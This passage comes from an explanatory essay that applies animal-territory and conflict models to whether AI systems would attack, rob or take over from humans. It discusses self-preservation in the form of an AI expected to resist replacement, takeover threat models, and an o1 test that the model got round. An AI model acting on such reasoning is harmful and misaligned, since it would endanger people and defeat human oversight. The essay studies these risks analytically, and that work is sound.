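A floater that is likely to die soon has little to gain by waiting for a vacancy. One that finds vacancies often can wait, and it has a lot to lose by fighting if fights are deadly.

In one of the paper's examples, owners and floaters both die from other causes at a rate of 0.5, each floater inspects ten occupied territories per unit of time, and half of all lost fights are fatal. The model's equations then give these values:

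| Share of encounters in which floaters challenge | Floaters per territory | Vacancies each floater finds per unit of time | That rate × d | Better choice for a floater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Challenge |
| One in ten | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | Either |
| All | 0.09 | 5.5 | 2.75 | Wait |

If all floaters respect owners, so many wait for each vacancy that a floater does better by challenging an owner. If all floaters challenge, so many die that only one is left for every eleven territories, and a survivor can expect to find a vacancy soon. The population settles at the point where floaters challenge in one encounter out of ten.

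Owners have no such reason to change. When fighting kills floaters, fewer challengers turn up, so a territory becomes more valuable to its holder, who gains even more by defending it. Owners therefore always defend and floaters usually leave, although neither side is stronger and the territory is worth the same to both. Kokko and colleagues called this outcome partial respect, which, unlike complete respect, explains why floaters approach owners at all.

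The result depends heavily on how deadly the fights are. When only one lost fight in ten was fatal and everything else stayed the same, partial respect disappeared, and a population in which everyone fought at the start continued that way.

Complete respect, in which floaters never challenge, is harder to sustain. It requires the owners' death rate to exceed 1/(1 + d). When respect is complete, that death rate equals the share of newborns that eventually get a territory by waiting, because each owner has one offspring per unit of time and each owner's death opens one place. This share must exceed one half if every defeat is fatal, two thirds if half of defeats are fatal, and 91 per cent if one in ten is fatal. The first figure matches the made-up example above, where an intruder with even odds should hold back only if its chance of finding a vacancy is above 0.50. The model supports Grafen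 on this point, since intruders respect owners completely only when most intruders will become owners.

### How often respect evolved

To find out how common each outcome was, Kokko and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of death rates, danger in fights and encounters with owners. They started each population with everyone fighting, because they reasoned that respect has to evolve from a state without it. In 398 cases everyone kept fighting. In 592 cases the population reached complete or partial respect for owners, and in 10 it reached the reversed rule.

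In those ten cases floaters hardly ever died from other causes, and the owners' death rate was on average 44 times the floaters' rate. Kokko and colleagues thought such a pattern extremely unlikely. This explains the rarity of the reversed rule better than the infinite regress does on its own, because it describes how populations would come to favour owners. But the reversed rule was stable in the model whenever complete or partial respect was, so a population that somehow began near it could remain there.

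The 592 cases also do not mean that about 59 per cent of territorial species respect ownership. Every value of d between 0 and 1 was equally likely in the random settings, so in the average setting half of all defeats were fatal, a rate probably far higher than in most animal fights.

Kokko and colleagues then added differences in strength. Half of all animals were born strong, and a strong animal always beat a weak one. The animals knew only whether they were owners or floaters, not their own strength or their opponent's. In the main comparison, challenges fell from about 40 per cent of encounters to about 23 per cent. Strong animals had accumulated as owners, making up 94 per cent of owners and 48 per cent of floaters, so a floater could expect to lose most of its fights.

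Across other settings the effect of strength was fairly small. In one, it lowered the rate at which intruders challenged owners from 100 to 78 per cent. Deaths and vacancies mattered more. Floaters challenged less when fights were more dangerous, when owners died more often and when floaters came across territories more quickly. They fought without restraint when they were short-lived, owners were long-lived and defeat was rarely fatal. Kokko and colleagues saw their results as a defence of convention, which they thought field studies had underrated by recording mainly the fights that took place. But floaters in their model respect owners only to the extent that waiting serves them better than fighting, which was Grafen's point.

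### When armed parties can coexist

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the economist Jack Hirshleifer studied anarchy, which he defined as any situation where parties take and defend resources with no authority above them. His examples include animal territories, gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, and disputes between miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush. Each party divides its effort between producing things and fighting over them. This arrangement can be stable, with every party armed and still holding some resources.

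Hirshleifer found that anarchy lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and each party's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. Otherwise, anarchy may give way to a more organised system, such as a hierarchy, or to what he called amorphy, in which nobody holds resources long enough to defend them. Fish in the open sea live this way because they eat their food where they find it.

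The first condition concerns the decisiveness of fighting, meaning how much a party gains by putting in more effort than its rival. *The Paradox of Power*, an online notebook on models of this kind, gives a standard formula:

p₁ = F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ)

F₁ and F₂ are the two sides' fighting efforts, p₁ is the first side's share of the spoils (or its chance of taking all of them), and m is decisiveness. A side that makes two or ten times its rival's effort gets these shares:

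| Decisiveness (m) | Twice the effort | Ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 76% |
| 1 | 67% | 91% |
| 3 | 89% | 99.9% |

With V = 2 and C = 6, the threat of injury restrains a party as long as its chance of winning is below 75 per cent. A party that made twice its rival's effort would still be below that level if m were 1, but well above it if m were 3. (The formula uses the ratio of the two efforts. Hirshleifer argued elsewhere that success might depend on the difference between them instead.)

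*Contributing to public defense in a contest model* (Bose, 2016) gives a version simple enough to work through by hand. Two sides own one unit of wealth between them, and each can turn some of its share into weapons. If either attacks, they divide the remaining wealth in proportion to their weapons, so m is 1. Suppose the poor side starts with 0.04 and the rich side with 0.96.

The poor side does best to turn everything it has into weapons. The rich side's best reply is to spend 0.16 on weapons, because further weapons would use up more wealth than they protect. That leaves 0.80 to divide. The poor side has a fifth of the weapons, so it gets 0.16, and the rich side gets 0.64. The poor side has quadrupled its wealth by attacking a much richer opponent, and the rich side has lost a third of its own.

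Bose then lets the two sides pay for a public defender that helps the victim of an attack. If the rich side starts with 0.96 of everything, enough defence to deter the poor side would cost it 0.46 and leave it with 0.50, so it would rather fight and keep 0.64. If it starts with 0.80, deterrence would cost 0.30 and again leave it with 0.50, but a fight would leave it with only about 0.31, so it would pay for the defence. Peace fails in this model once the rich side owns more than about 91 per cent of everything.

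Bose notes that in most models of this kind the poorer side is more likely to be the aggressor. This resembles the desperado effect, but Grafen's intruders fight because they have nothing to lose, while Bose's poorer side fights because a small investment in weapons gives it a claim on a large fortune.

Weakness can also keep a party peaceful. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) models a government and rebels who can go to war over how they divide resources. A much weaker side may accept a poor share because it would probably lose even with the best of luck, while evenly matched sides accept only a nearly equal division. In *Achieving Generational Peace in Mali through Intergenerational Mean-Field-Type Game-based Incentives* (2026), peace is stable only if every group gains from it, and the group with the fewest resources matters most. In that model, the technology of fighting affects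 how intense a war becomes but not whether peace lasts, so Hirshleifer's first condition may depend on how he set up his model.

Hausken (2006), in *The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production*, found another exception. Hirshleifer treated each party as a single actor, but Hausken modeled it as a group whose members each decide how much to contribute to the fighting. Armed coexistence then survived even when fighting was highly decisive and income requirements were strict, though it became easier to upset as fighting became more decisive.

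The balance between attack and defence also matters. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because small arsenals are then enough to deter an attack. As the advantage shifts towards attack, their overall welfare first falls and then rises, though the rise need not mean that their borders are safer.

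### If the excluded party were an AI

Grafen, Kokko and Hirshleifer built these models for animals, people and states, so extending them to AI is speculative. Grafen's argument fits best where AI systems are no stronger than humans. Such systems own nothing under present law, and humans own nearly everything the systems might want. Humans and AIs would not take turns as owners, so ownership would be a divisive asymmetry. A young animal gives way to an older one because it will be old one day, but an AI would not become an owner later unless people arranged it, which is one argument for giving AIs property.

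An AI might also be short of time, because developers often replace a model within months. A system that wants to keep pursuing its own goals therefore resembles a short-lived floater. If it expects to achieve nothing by complying, it does better to resist, even if resistance has only a 5 per cent chance of success. The desperado effect is therefore a reason to expect attacks from AIs that would probably lose.

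The problem is worse if AIs can be copied. If backups usually survive, so that defeat destroys an AI's prospects only one time in a hundred (d = 0.01), complete respect in Kokko's model would require 99 per cent of newcomers to obtain holdings by waiting. The feedback that produces partial respect would also weaken, since fights would do little to reduce the number of rivals for each vacancy. Coexistence in Hausken's model was stabilised by disagreements over who should contribute, which copies of one AI might avoid. People could make defeat more damaging by shutting down every copy of a system that attacked, provided they could find them all.

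However, the comparison with floaters has a serious weakness. Natural selection favours animals that fight for a chance to breed, but an AI need not want anything that requires holdings of its own. A system that wanted only to prove theorems could be content owning nothing, and it would have something to lose by fighting if its makers would keep it running for as long as it behaved. How desperate an AI is depends on what it wants and what it can expect from peace.

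A superintelligence that already held most of the world's resources would not be a desperado. Humans would be the poor side, and whether they would gain by attacking depends on m. In Bose's arithmetic, the side with 0.04 quadrupled its wealth by attacking when m was 1. If m were 3 and both sides had the same weapons as before, the poor side would end up with about 0.01, less than it started with. Force that decisive would protect the AI from desperate humans, but it would also remove much of the danger that might have kept the AI from taking what they had left.

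Hirshleifer's second condition could fail without any attack. People need food, water and energy to live, and an AI that outbid them for land and electricity could push their incomes below subsistence while respecting all their boundaries.

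## The view that the strong hold back to protect trade and trust

A party that is almost sure to win a fight has little to fear from the fight itself, so only later losses can restrain it. For example, a shopkeeper will stop supplying a man who robs him, and the neighbours will start locking their doors. In the restraint inequality, L stands for these later losses.

Writers who apply this reasoning to AI disagree about what an AI would lose by robbing people. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that it would mainly lose human labour, which it could no longer buy. The essayist Guive Assadi thinks it would endanger its own property. Thompson thinks it would lose the goods that people would have produced later. The disagreement matters most if human work one day stops being worth paying for.

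### Why humans and AIs might attack each other

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, consider moderately powerful AIs, which people cannot reliably control but which could not be sure of defeating humanity. Under current law, such an AI belongs to the company that made it. If its goals only partly match the company's, the company will want to retrain or replace it, and police and courts will side with the company. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to disable people before they disable it.

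Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by turning on the other whatever the other does, although both would gain if neither did. Their payoffs are illustrative, and only the order matters. The AIs' payoff comes first in each pair:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
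| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AIs do better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back.

Threatening the AIs with punishment does not help, because they already expect people to shut them down. Promising not to delete them helps only under some payoffs. Suppose people make the AIs work for them but treat them well enough that an obedient AI gets 1,500, which leaves 3,500 for humans. The AIs then prefer obeying to fighting, and humans prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 to humans instead of 5,000, no such arrangement would be stable. The AIs would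 need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave humans less than 2,999, and humans could get 3,000 by leaving obedient AIs alone. The promise is also hard to believe, because anything it gives the AIs comes out of the humans' share, so people would be tempted to take it back.

### How contracts change the game

An agreement not to attack would be worthless, because a side that broke it and won could abolish the courts. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on small deals. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time, and if the buyer withheld the computing time, a court could order him to provide it. For this the AI needs the right to make contracts, to own what it earns, and to sue anyone who damages it. Salib and Goldstein would not give it rights to improve itself, copy itself or have privacy, since any of these could upset the balance of power.

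In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side. An attack still brings the attacker 5,000, but only once, and it ends the trading, so the attacker loses the value of all later deals, L. After 1,667 deals each side has earned 5,001, so a party that expects to make at least that many deals does better by keeping the peace.

This sum leaves out discounting, the lower value a party puts on later gains. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would in general just mean that more deals were needed, but at some discount rates no number of deals can match an attack. If each deal is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/0.001 = 3,000, which is less than an attack. Trade is worth more than an attack only if the discount per deal is below 0.06 per cent. Parties that trade thousands of times a day could meet this condition easily, because so little time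 passes between deals. However, a risk that the trading will end also lowers the value of later deals. If every deal has one chance in a thousand of being the last, because AIs may stop needing what people sell, the series is again worth about 3,000.

Restraint would be even harder to sustain if both sides knew which deal would be the last. Each would want to attack at that point, so each would want to attack one deal earlier, before the other could, and so on back to the first deal. Salib and Goldstein accept that their result requires a game with no fixed end.

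Even valuable trade does not remove the temptation to strike first, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking. Under the payoffs above, if long-run trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. A chance of one in six is enough if trade is worth 10,000, but the side has to be 99.9 per cent sure if trade is worth 5,001. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs legal rights would help here too, as a public sign that people intend to trade.

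They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these cases could replace the other with machines.

### Whether AIs would want human workers

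People could sell AIs land and minerals for a while, but after that they would have only their labour to sell. Salib and Goldstein concede that their scheme fails if human labour becomes worthless to AIs. They think this may take much longer than most people expect, because of comparative advantage. A worker who is worse at everything can still be worth hiring if the better worker's time is valuable enough.

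In their example, a tax lawyer earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost fees. An accountant who needs a full hour charges $300, so the lawyer hires the accountant. Similarly, an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible might pay people to look after its servers, even if it could do this better itself, because it would rather use its chips to search for primes.

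Whether a powerful AI would hold back to protect trade depends on what it is short of. Supporting human workers does not use up computer chips, so an AI short of chips could trade food or energy for human labor and come out ahead. But an AI short of energy would see human workers as a wasteful use of it. Salib and Goldstein say that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

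Comparative advantage also leaves out the option of taking a trading partner's resources and using them to replace the partner. The lawyer can hire the accountant or do the job herself, but she cannot turn the accountant's house and food into a second lawyer. An AI might be able to turn the land and power that support a worker into machines that do more than the worker did. The worker's labour would still have some value, but less than the resources that keep the worker alive.

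### The fear of being next

Guive's argument does not depend on people working. He imagines a future in which AIs do every job and people live off their land and shares. The AIs would lose no labour by robbing these people, but the robbery would show that the strong can take the property of the weak, and each AI would have to ask whether it might be next. Workers and investors who feared this would work and invest less, so there would also be less to buy with the loot.

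Guive's main example is Alaska, which has roughly $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other forty-nine states could change the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they could easily win a war against them. They hold back partly out of concern for Alaskans, but Guive thinks the main reason is that no one would feel that their property was safe afterwards. He also points to Russia after the 1917 revolution, when the Bolsheviks confiscated nearly all factories and land. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he said that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. A civil war caused some of this damage. More importantly, the Bolsheviks were taking from the people who grew the grain and ran the factories, so the collapse doesn't show what would happen if a government robbed only people who produced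 nothing.

An economy can function only if somebody's property is safe, but the AIs could agree on a rule that leaves humans out. Guive considers three such rules and treats them as competing focal points.

Guive accepts that his argument for property would fail if a single AI suddenly surpassed everyone else, because it would have no trading partners to frighten off. He thinks this unlikely. Software progress would have to feed on itself, which requires each doubling of the total research effort on AI software to more than double the software's efficiency. He gives this condition about even odds on recent data, but puts a runaway process at only 5–10 per cent, because the supply of chips and outside data could not grow as fast as the software. He expects AIs to enter the economy gradually because their abilities are so uneven. When he wrote, around the start of 2026, the best models could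 solve olympiad problems but struggled to book a flight. Such examples date quickly, but his argument depends only on a long enough period in which AIs rely on human property law and build up savings under it.

The AIs might instead limit property rights to those who are best at coordinating with one another. Guive replies that even very rational parties find it hard to prove what they know and to make binding promises, and that neural networks are too opaque for AIs to solve these problems by reading each other's code. He adds that Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it doesn't steal his stock. However, Amazon is also subject to a state that would punish the theft.

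The remaining rule would protect property only for AIs. Guive sees no reason for AIs to divide the world this way when mixed groups of humans and AIs could have more in common. He thinks denying rights to every AI would make the division much more obvious, just as slavery gave slaves a reason to treat all free people as enemies.

A small calculation shows how much the fear of being next has to do. Suppose that people own 5 per cent of everything, AIs own the rest, and the AIs would divide the loot in proportion to what they already have. Each AI would then hold 95 units if it left people alone and 100 if it joined the robbery. Joining is a bad bargain if it adds more than five percentage points to the AI's chance of losing everything later. If people owned half of everything, the added risk would have to be more than fifty points. The fear of being next is therefore a better protection for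 people who own little than for people who own a great deal, and at the start humans will own nearly everything. (The sum ignores the fall in investment, which would strengthen Guive's case, and the fact that the AI's own loss may be far off, which would weaken it.)

### Where the AIs would draw the line

Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, doubted that AIs would see themselves in the people they robbed. AIs that still did useful work could agree to take only from those who did none. The distinction is clear, and a productive AI would be safe under such an agreement.

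Guive replied that no AI can count on staying useful. Further progress may make it obsolete, and it will then be in the same position as the humans, with savings and nothing to sell. He said that a rule against feeding those who don't work is therefore bad for AIs, as it is for anyone who plans to retire.

This resembles Grafen's point that young animals have a reason to give way to old ones, because they will be old themselves one day. In both cases newcomers give way to their elders, and Grafen found that deference in this direction could be stable.

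The penalty for breaking the rule is much less direct for an AI, though. An animal that attacks its elders may die in the fight, but an AI that robs humans may be in no danger from them. It loses only if later AIs follow its example when they would otherwise have behaved better, and a later AI might rob it even if it had treated people well. Animals that live long enough also become old themselves, whereas no AI will become human. If later AIs understood the precedent as "take from humans" rather than "take from the obsolete", an ageing AI could feel quite safe.

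Guive's reply also works only if progress continues. If it stopped, the last generation of AIs would never become obsolete and would have no reason to spare the generation before. That generation would expect to be robbed whatever it did, so it would have no reason to spare its own predecessors, and so on back to the first generation, which would have no reason to spare humans. Filan thought progress might eventually reach physical limits, though he found it plausible that it would continue for a long time. Guive answered that changes in fashion or in how companies work could still put an AI out of a job.

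An AI that was sure of its own future might still depend on weaker AIs that were unsure of theirs. Guive suggested that the weaker AIs might strike or demand higher pay if they saw it rob people. Filan pointed out that the strongest AI could seize their computers and run copies of itself on them, which no human employer can do to a workforce. Guive replied that computers are easy to break, so the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their own first.

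Filan also raised the way people treat animals. AIs may one day have people in their power, but few people have stopped killing pigs to set a good example for them. Guive answered that pigs don't follow a rule against killing either, and that most people have never thought about AI successors, whereas AIs will know that theirs are coming. The reply is fair, but it also means that the fear of being next has had little effect on humans, the only species in which anyone could have observed it.

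Guive was more troubled by Filan's suggestion that a single robbery could set off others. Filan supposed that each AI might have a 0.5 per cent chance of taking people's property. With 100 AIs acting independently, the chance of at least one robbery would be 39 per cent. After a robbery, the other AIs would have less trust left to protect. Guive hoped that AIs would police one another to prevent this. In the AXRP interview he put the risk of human extinction or something similar at roughly 5–10 per cent if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not.

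### Thompson's patient robber

Thompson begins with a case in which people can still punish an AI. The AI wants zinc that belongs to humans and can either buy it or steal it. If it steals, people decide whether to punish it, for example by cutting its electricity. In a made-up example, the AI gets 3 from buying, 5 from stealing without punishment, and −4 from stealing with punishment. If people would lose 10 from the theft and 4 from punishing it, they will punish it, so the AI foresees this and buys the zinc. If they would lose only 2 from the theft, they won't punish it, and the AI steals. Thompson compares this to the way societies put up with some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much.

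A superintelligence could escape any human punishment, so he then takes that protection away and asks what is left.

**Rival AIs.** Suppose several superintelligences each control a territory, and people can move some of their production from one to another. The local AI can steal everything, or it can skim, taking little enough that people stay. Say that stealing brings 10 this year and only 2 a year after people leave, while skimming brings 6 every year. Let δ be the value today of one unit next year. Skimming is worth 6/(1 − δ) and stealing is worth 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ), so the AI skims if δ is at least one half. In general, where S is the gain from stealing, T the yearly gain from skimming and s the yearly gain after people have left, it skims if

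δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

This works only if people have somewhere better to go. Thompson assumes that the rival takes less, perhaps because it wants less zinc. If every AI were equally greedy, or if they colluded, nobody would gain by moving.

**A patient monopolist.** The same inequality applies if people cannot leave, but for a different reason. If the AI takes everything, people have no incentive to produce much afterward, so its later income falls. A patient AI therefore taxes them and leaves enough to keep them working. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can make backups and has most of its existence ahead of it. He thinks it might even bind itself to a fixed tax so that people would produce more. He acknowledges that this restraint is compatible with slavery, since an owner who wanted the most from human workers would feed, educate and heal them as far as doing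 so was profitable.

In the last case, payment in advance, the AI has only one chance to deal with people and no stake in their future. It would take any surplus they produced, so they produce only what they need to live on, which is hardly worth stealing, and offer to make more if the AI pays first. If trade is worth 6 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 3, the AI will pay as long as it values later goods at least half as much as goods now. Thompson describes human welfare as getting worse from each case to the next, but by his own payoffs people paid in advance do as well as in an ordinary market, and better than people who pay the monopolist's tax.

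He concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient.

That conclusion depends on the AI wanting what people will make. In the zinc example, people own and produce the zinc, so an AI that robs them loses future zinc. But suppose the AI could clear people away and get 8 a year by running the mines itself. Stealing everything is now worth 10 + 8δ/(1 − δ), while taxing is still worth 6/(1 − δ). Stealing is worth more at every value of δ, and its advantage grows with the AI's patience, whereas patience favored restraint when the AI needed people to produce the zinc.

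The other protections also fail if an AI doesn't want people's output. It loses nothing when they take that output to a rival, and they cannot bargain by refusing to produce it. Thompson does say in a footnote that a superintelligence would probably value human output because of comparative advantage, so his model rests on much the same assumption as Salib and Goldstein's.

He also considers an AI that needs nothing from humans and has no interest in their resources. It would have little reason to steal from them, but it might harm them by accident, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop. It is hard to see what they would pay with, since the AI has no interest in their resources. If it did want something they had and were strong enough, it could take the payment without stopping the pollution.

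### What would protect people who produce nothing

In Salib and Goldstein's model, peace depends on human labour once people have sold their other resources. In Thompson's three cases without punishment, it depends on human output. None of these gives an AI a reason to spare people who produce nothing. Thompson's opening case does, because a government can punish someone for robbing a pensioner as readily as for robbing a miner, but only while the government is stronger than the robber.

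Of the three arguments, only Guive's offers a reason why AIs that no human government can punish might leave idle people alone. But those people's livelihoods would depend on what they own. Someone with shares or land could live on the income, but someone with no property and no work to sell would have only his body for the AIs to respect, and would depend on charity or on a state that could still collect taxes. The argument also works only if there are many AIs, at different levels of ability, that expect to become obsolete and see the robbery of humans as a threat to themselves.

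Weakness may offer some safety, since people who cannot resist an AI also cannot obstruct it, and it may have no reason to go out of its way to harm them. But this lowers V only if they have nothing the AI wants.

If they are, the two sides might still avoid a war by making a deal, because war destroys things that both could use. How much people would keep depends on what the AI would lose by fighting. Suppose that idle people own assets worth 100, and that an AI has a 99 per cent chance of winning them in a war but would lose 5 by fighting it. The AI expects to gain 94 from war, so people would have to give it at least 94 to prevent one and could keep at most 6. If the AI would also lose trust among other AIs that is worth 20 to it, its expected gain falls to 74, and people could keep as much as 26.

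## The view that a superintelligence would take what humans have

In the bargain just described, idle people could keep something only because the AI would lose something in a war. The most pessimistic writers expect a superintelligence to lose almost nothing by attacking. With w close to 1, it would hold back only if V were less than K + L, and these writers think K + L would be so small that almost any V would exceed it.

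The best-known pessimists are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the main claim of their book is that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it.

### Sunlight worth $77

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky argues against the hope that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He imagines an AI that encloses the Sun in a shell of collectors to capture all its light. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that light, so the AI would lose that share by leaving a gap for Earth. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Yudkowsky argues that having vast resources wouldn't by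 itself lead the AI to give up the sunlight, just as being rich doesn't lead Arnault to send you $77.

The inequality compares V with K + L, not with everything the AI owns, as the hopeful argument does. An AI with a thousand suns would still gain a little by closing the gap. If nobody could penalize it for doing so, and it didn't care what happened on Earth, it would have no reason to leave the gap open.

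Arnault doesn't rob strangers of $77 either, though he could afford to hire someone to do it, because the law and his reputation give him a large L. People already use the sunlight that reaches Earth, so closing the gap is closer to robbery than to refusing a gift. But that distinction makes no difference to an AI with no L.

The AI might not have to cross a boundary, since nobody controls the space around the Sun. If it captured the Sun's light there, Earth would freeze even if the AI never entered anyone's house or farm.

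Yudkowsky claims only that being rich isn't enough to make Arnault pay for something he has no interest in. He doesn't deny that Arnault gives money away. An AI that did want people to live would hardly need a large solar system to sustain them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people would need about 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

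### What trade would be worth

People might hope to trade with a superintelligence for the sunlight they need. Yudkowsky compares this to trying to get $77 from the billionaire Bernard Arnault by selling him a biscuit. Even if Arnault valued the biscuit at $77, he would buy one from someone who charged less. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that wanted what humans offered would get it in a way that used fewer resources than leaving them their sunlight.

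Those who expect trade to protect people usually appeal to comparative advantage, so Yudkowsky works through an example. Two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia is better at making both:

| | Hours for 10 hot dogs | Hours for 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Freedonia** | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| **Sylvania** | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

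In the last column, Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, and both countries save time. Yudkowsky objects that this calculation assumes Sylvania's workers will continue to exist. If their land and food could support 45 hours of Freedonian work instead, Freedonia would gain 45 hours by conquest, minus any hours lost to the conquest, but only one hour by trading. The lost trade would add far too little to L.

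He gives the example of horses, which comparative advantage did not save from slaughter when cars arrived, because a horse's work was no longer always worth the price of its hay. It also did not stop Europeans from taking land in the Americas, where the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land.

### Whether an AI would ever have enough

V would be zero for an AI that already had all the energy it wanted. Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect that at least one AI would want more. If a company's AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel, the company would consider that a failure and build another. Companies also make more money from systems that persist with hard problems. OpenAI's o1 model showed this kind of persistence in a 2024 test, a hacking exercise in which the target computer failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test's software,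 started the target itself and retrieved the answer from it.

That episode shows persistence at an assigned task, which is much weaker than wanting all the sunlight there is. Yudkowsky addresses this gap with more technical arguments. A lazy AI might build a tireless successor, since a successor that achieved far more would also achieve the little that the lazy one wanted. And if training leaves an AI with a hundred different goals, it would want more energy even if only one of those goals were always slightly better served by having more. These arguments make it seem unlikely that V is exactly zero, at least across many AIs, but they don't show that V would be large.

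Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, makes a similar point about Earth. Plants and animals contain energy, and an AI could harvest it in addition to the Sun's far larger supply. Doing so would be worthwhile if the energy gained from the biosphere (V) exceeded the energy used to collect it (K). The extra energy might give the AI's spacecraft a head start, which could let them reach a few more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried those galaxies out of range.

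### Why even worthless land might be worth attacking

Soares also argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another. Even if humans themselves posed no threat to the first, a second AI just as capable could be a serious threat to it.

In the hawk-dove game the prize is the territory, so nobody attacks the owner of barren territory. But an AI worried about rivals also gains by removing the owner. People living on bare rock, with nothing the AI could use, would still be worth attacking if they might one day make computer chips there. V is then the value of what people hold plus the AI's expected loss from what they might build.

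The second part can be much larger than the first. Suppose a rival would take half of everything the AI has:

| Chance that people build a rival | Expected loss, as a share of the AI's resources | Compared with Earth's sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 in 10,000 | about a million times as much |
| 1 in a million | 5 in 10 million | about 1,100 times as much |
| 1 in a billion | 5 in 10 billion | about the same |

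The AI could guard people instead of killing them. Soares thinks killing would be easier than keeping watch over clever prisoners trying to outwit their guards. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed in a comment on Soares's essay. He thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could bring the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. The researcher Carl Shulman added that several superintelligent guards for each person would need few resources compared with keeping the people alive.

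If they are right, guarding people brings V back down to about the value of the sunlight. That would not save anyone from an AI with no K or L and no concern for people, which would simply choose whichever was cheaper. But it does mean that a very small reason to spare people could be enough. (Life under such guards would also involve a good deal of intrusion, since they would have to know what everyone was building.)

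A weaker AI would find it harder to guard people. Christiano thinks such a system might kill a great many people while taking over, either to carry out threats or because it had no other way to be sure of controlling them. He considers war between AIs the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. Developing a few days faster makes almost no difference to what AIs can get as a group, but it might win one AI a much larger share, so that AI would be tempted to take what humans have to get ahead. Rivals, which raise L by giving an AI a reputation to protect, can therefore also raise V. Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive lead too quickly for a long war to occur.

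### Property among AIs

Most of the arguments for a large L depend on other AIs. Guive, for example, thinks each AI would not rob people because it would fear being robbed next. Yudkowsky and Soares respond to this kind of argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book.

People who hold this view doubt there will be many AIs of similar ability. One might overtake the rest, or several might agree to build a joint successor. They also argue that even if many AIs upheld a system of property, the AIs could respect each other's holdings and ignore those of humans. People who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that the farmer is a thief. Likewise, an AI that took human land would not lose the trust of other AIs, and L would stay near zero.

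The comparison with the hen assumes that AIs will put humans in a separate category, which Guive disputes because AIs may become obsolete too. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in effect, that AIs won't have to judge one another by how they treat humans. They might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy, or jointly build a third AI to carry out their agreements. Humans could not take part because they could not tell an honest design from a fraudulent one. Guive doubts that AIs could verify each other's intentions so easily, so how much L protects humans may depend on whether AIs learn to do this before or after they can rob people safely.

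Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make the big decisions by running across a board marked with options. They don't claim to know how or when the arrangement would end, but they are confident that the humans would eventually be in charge. Human law does let babies own estates that adults manage for them, but the adults who enforce that law were once babies themselves, and most are fond of babies.

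### When the balance of power is shifting

A superintelligence would probably not start with a w close to 1. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein considers AIs roughly as powerful as humanity. He leaves out much stronger ones because they would lose almost nothing by fighting, just as people lose almost nothing by stepping on an anthill.

The two sides must roughly agree on who would win a war, and how likely that is, to settle on a deal that avoids one. Goldstein thinks humans and AIs may not agree, since AI abilities are hard to measure and there has never been a war of this kind. Even if they did, a deal might not last, because the AIs' chance of winning would be rising.

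In a made-up example, humans and an AI divide one unit of wealth each year for two years. The AI has a 10 per cent chance of winning a war in the first year and a 90 per cent chance in the second. The winner takes everything from then on, but war destroys a fifth of the wealth.

| | Humans' total | AI's total |
|---|---|---|
| **War in the first year** | 1.44 | 0.16 |
| **Humans get everything in the first year, then the two sides bargain again** | at most 1.28 | at least 0.72 |
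| **The AI keeps a promise to give humans 0.75 each year** | 1.50 | 0.50 |

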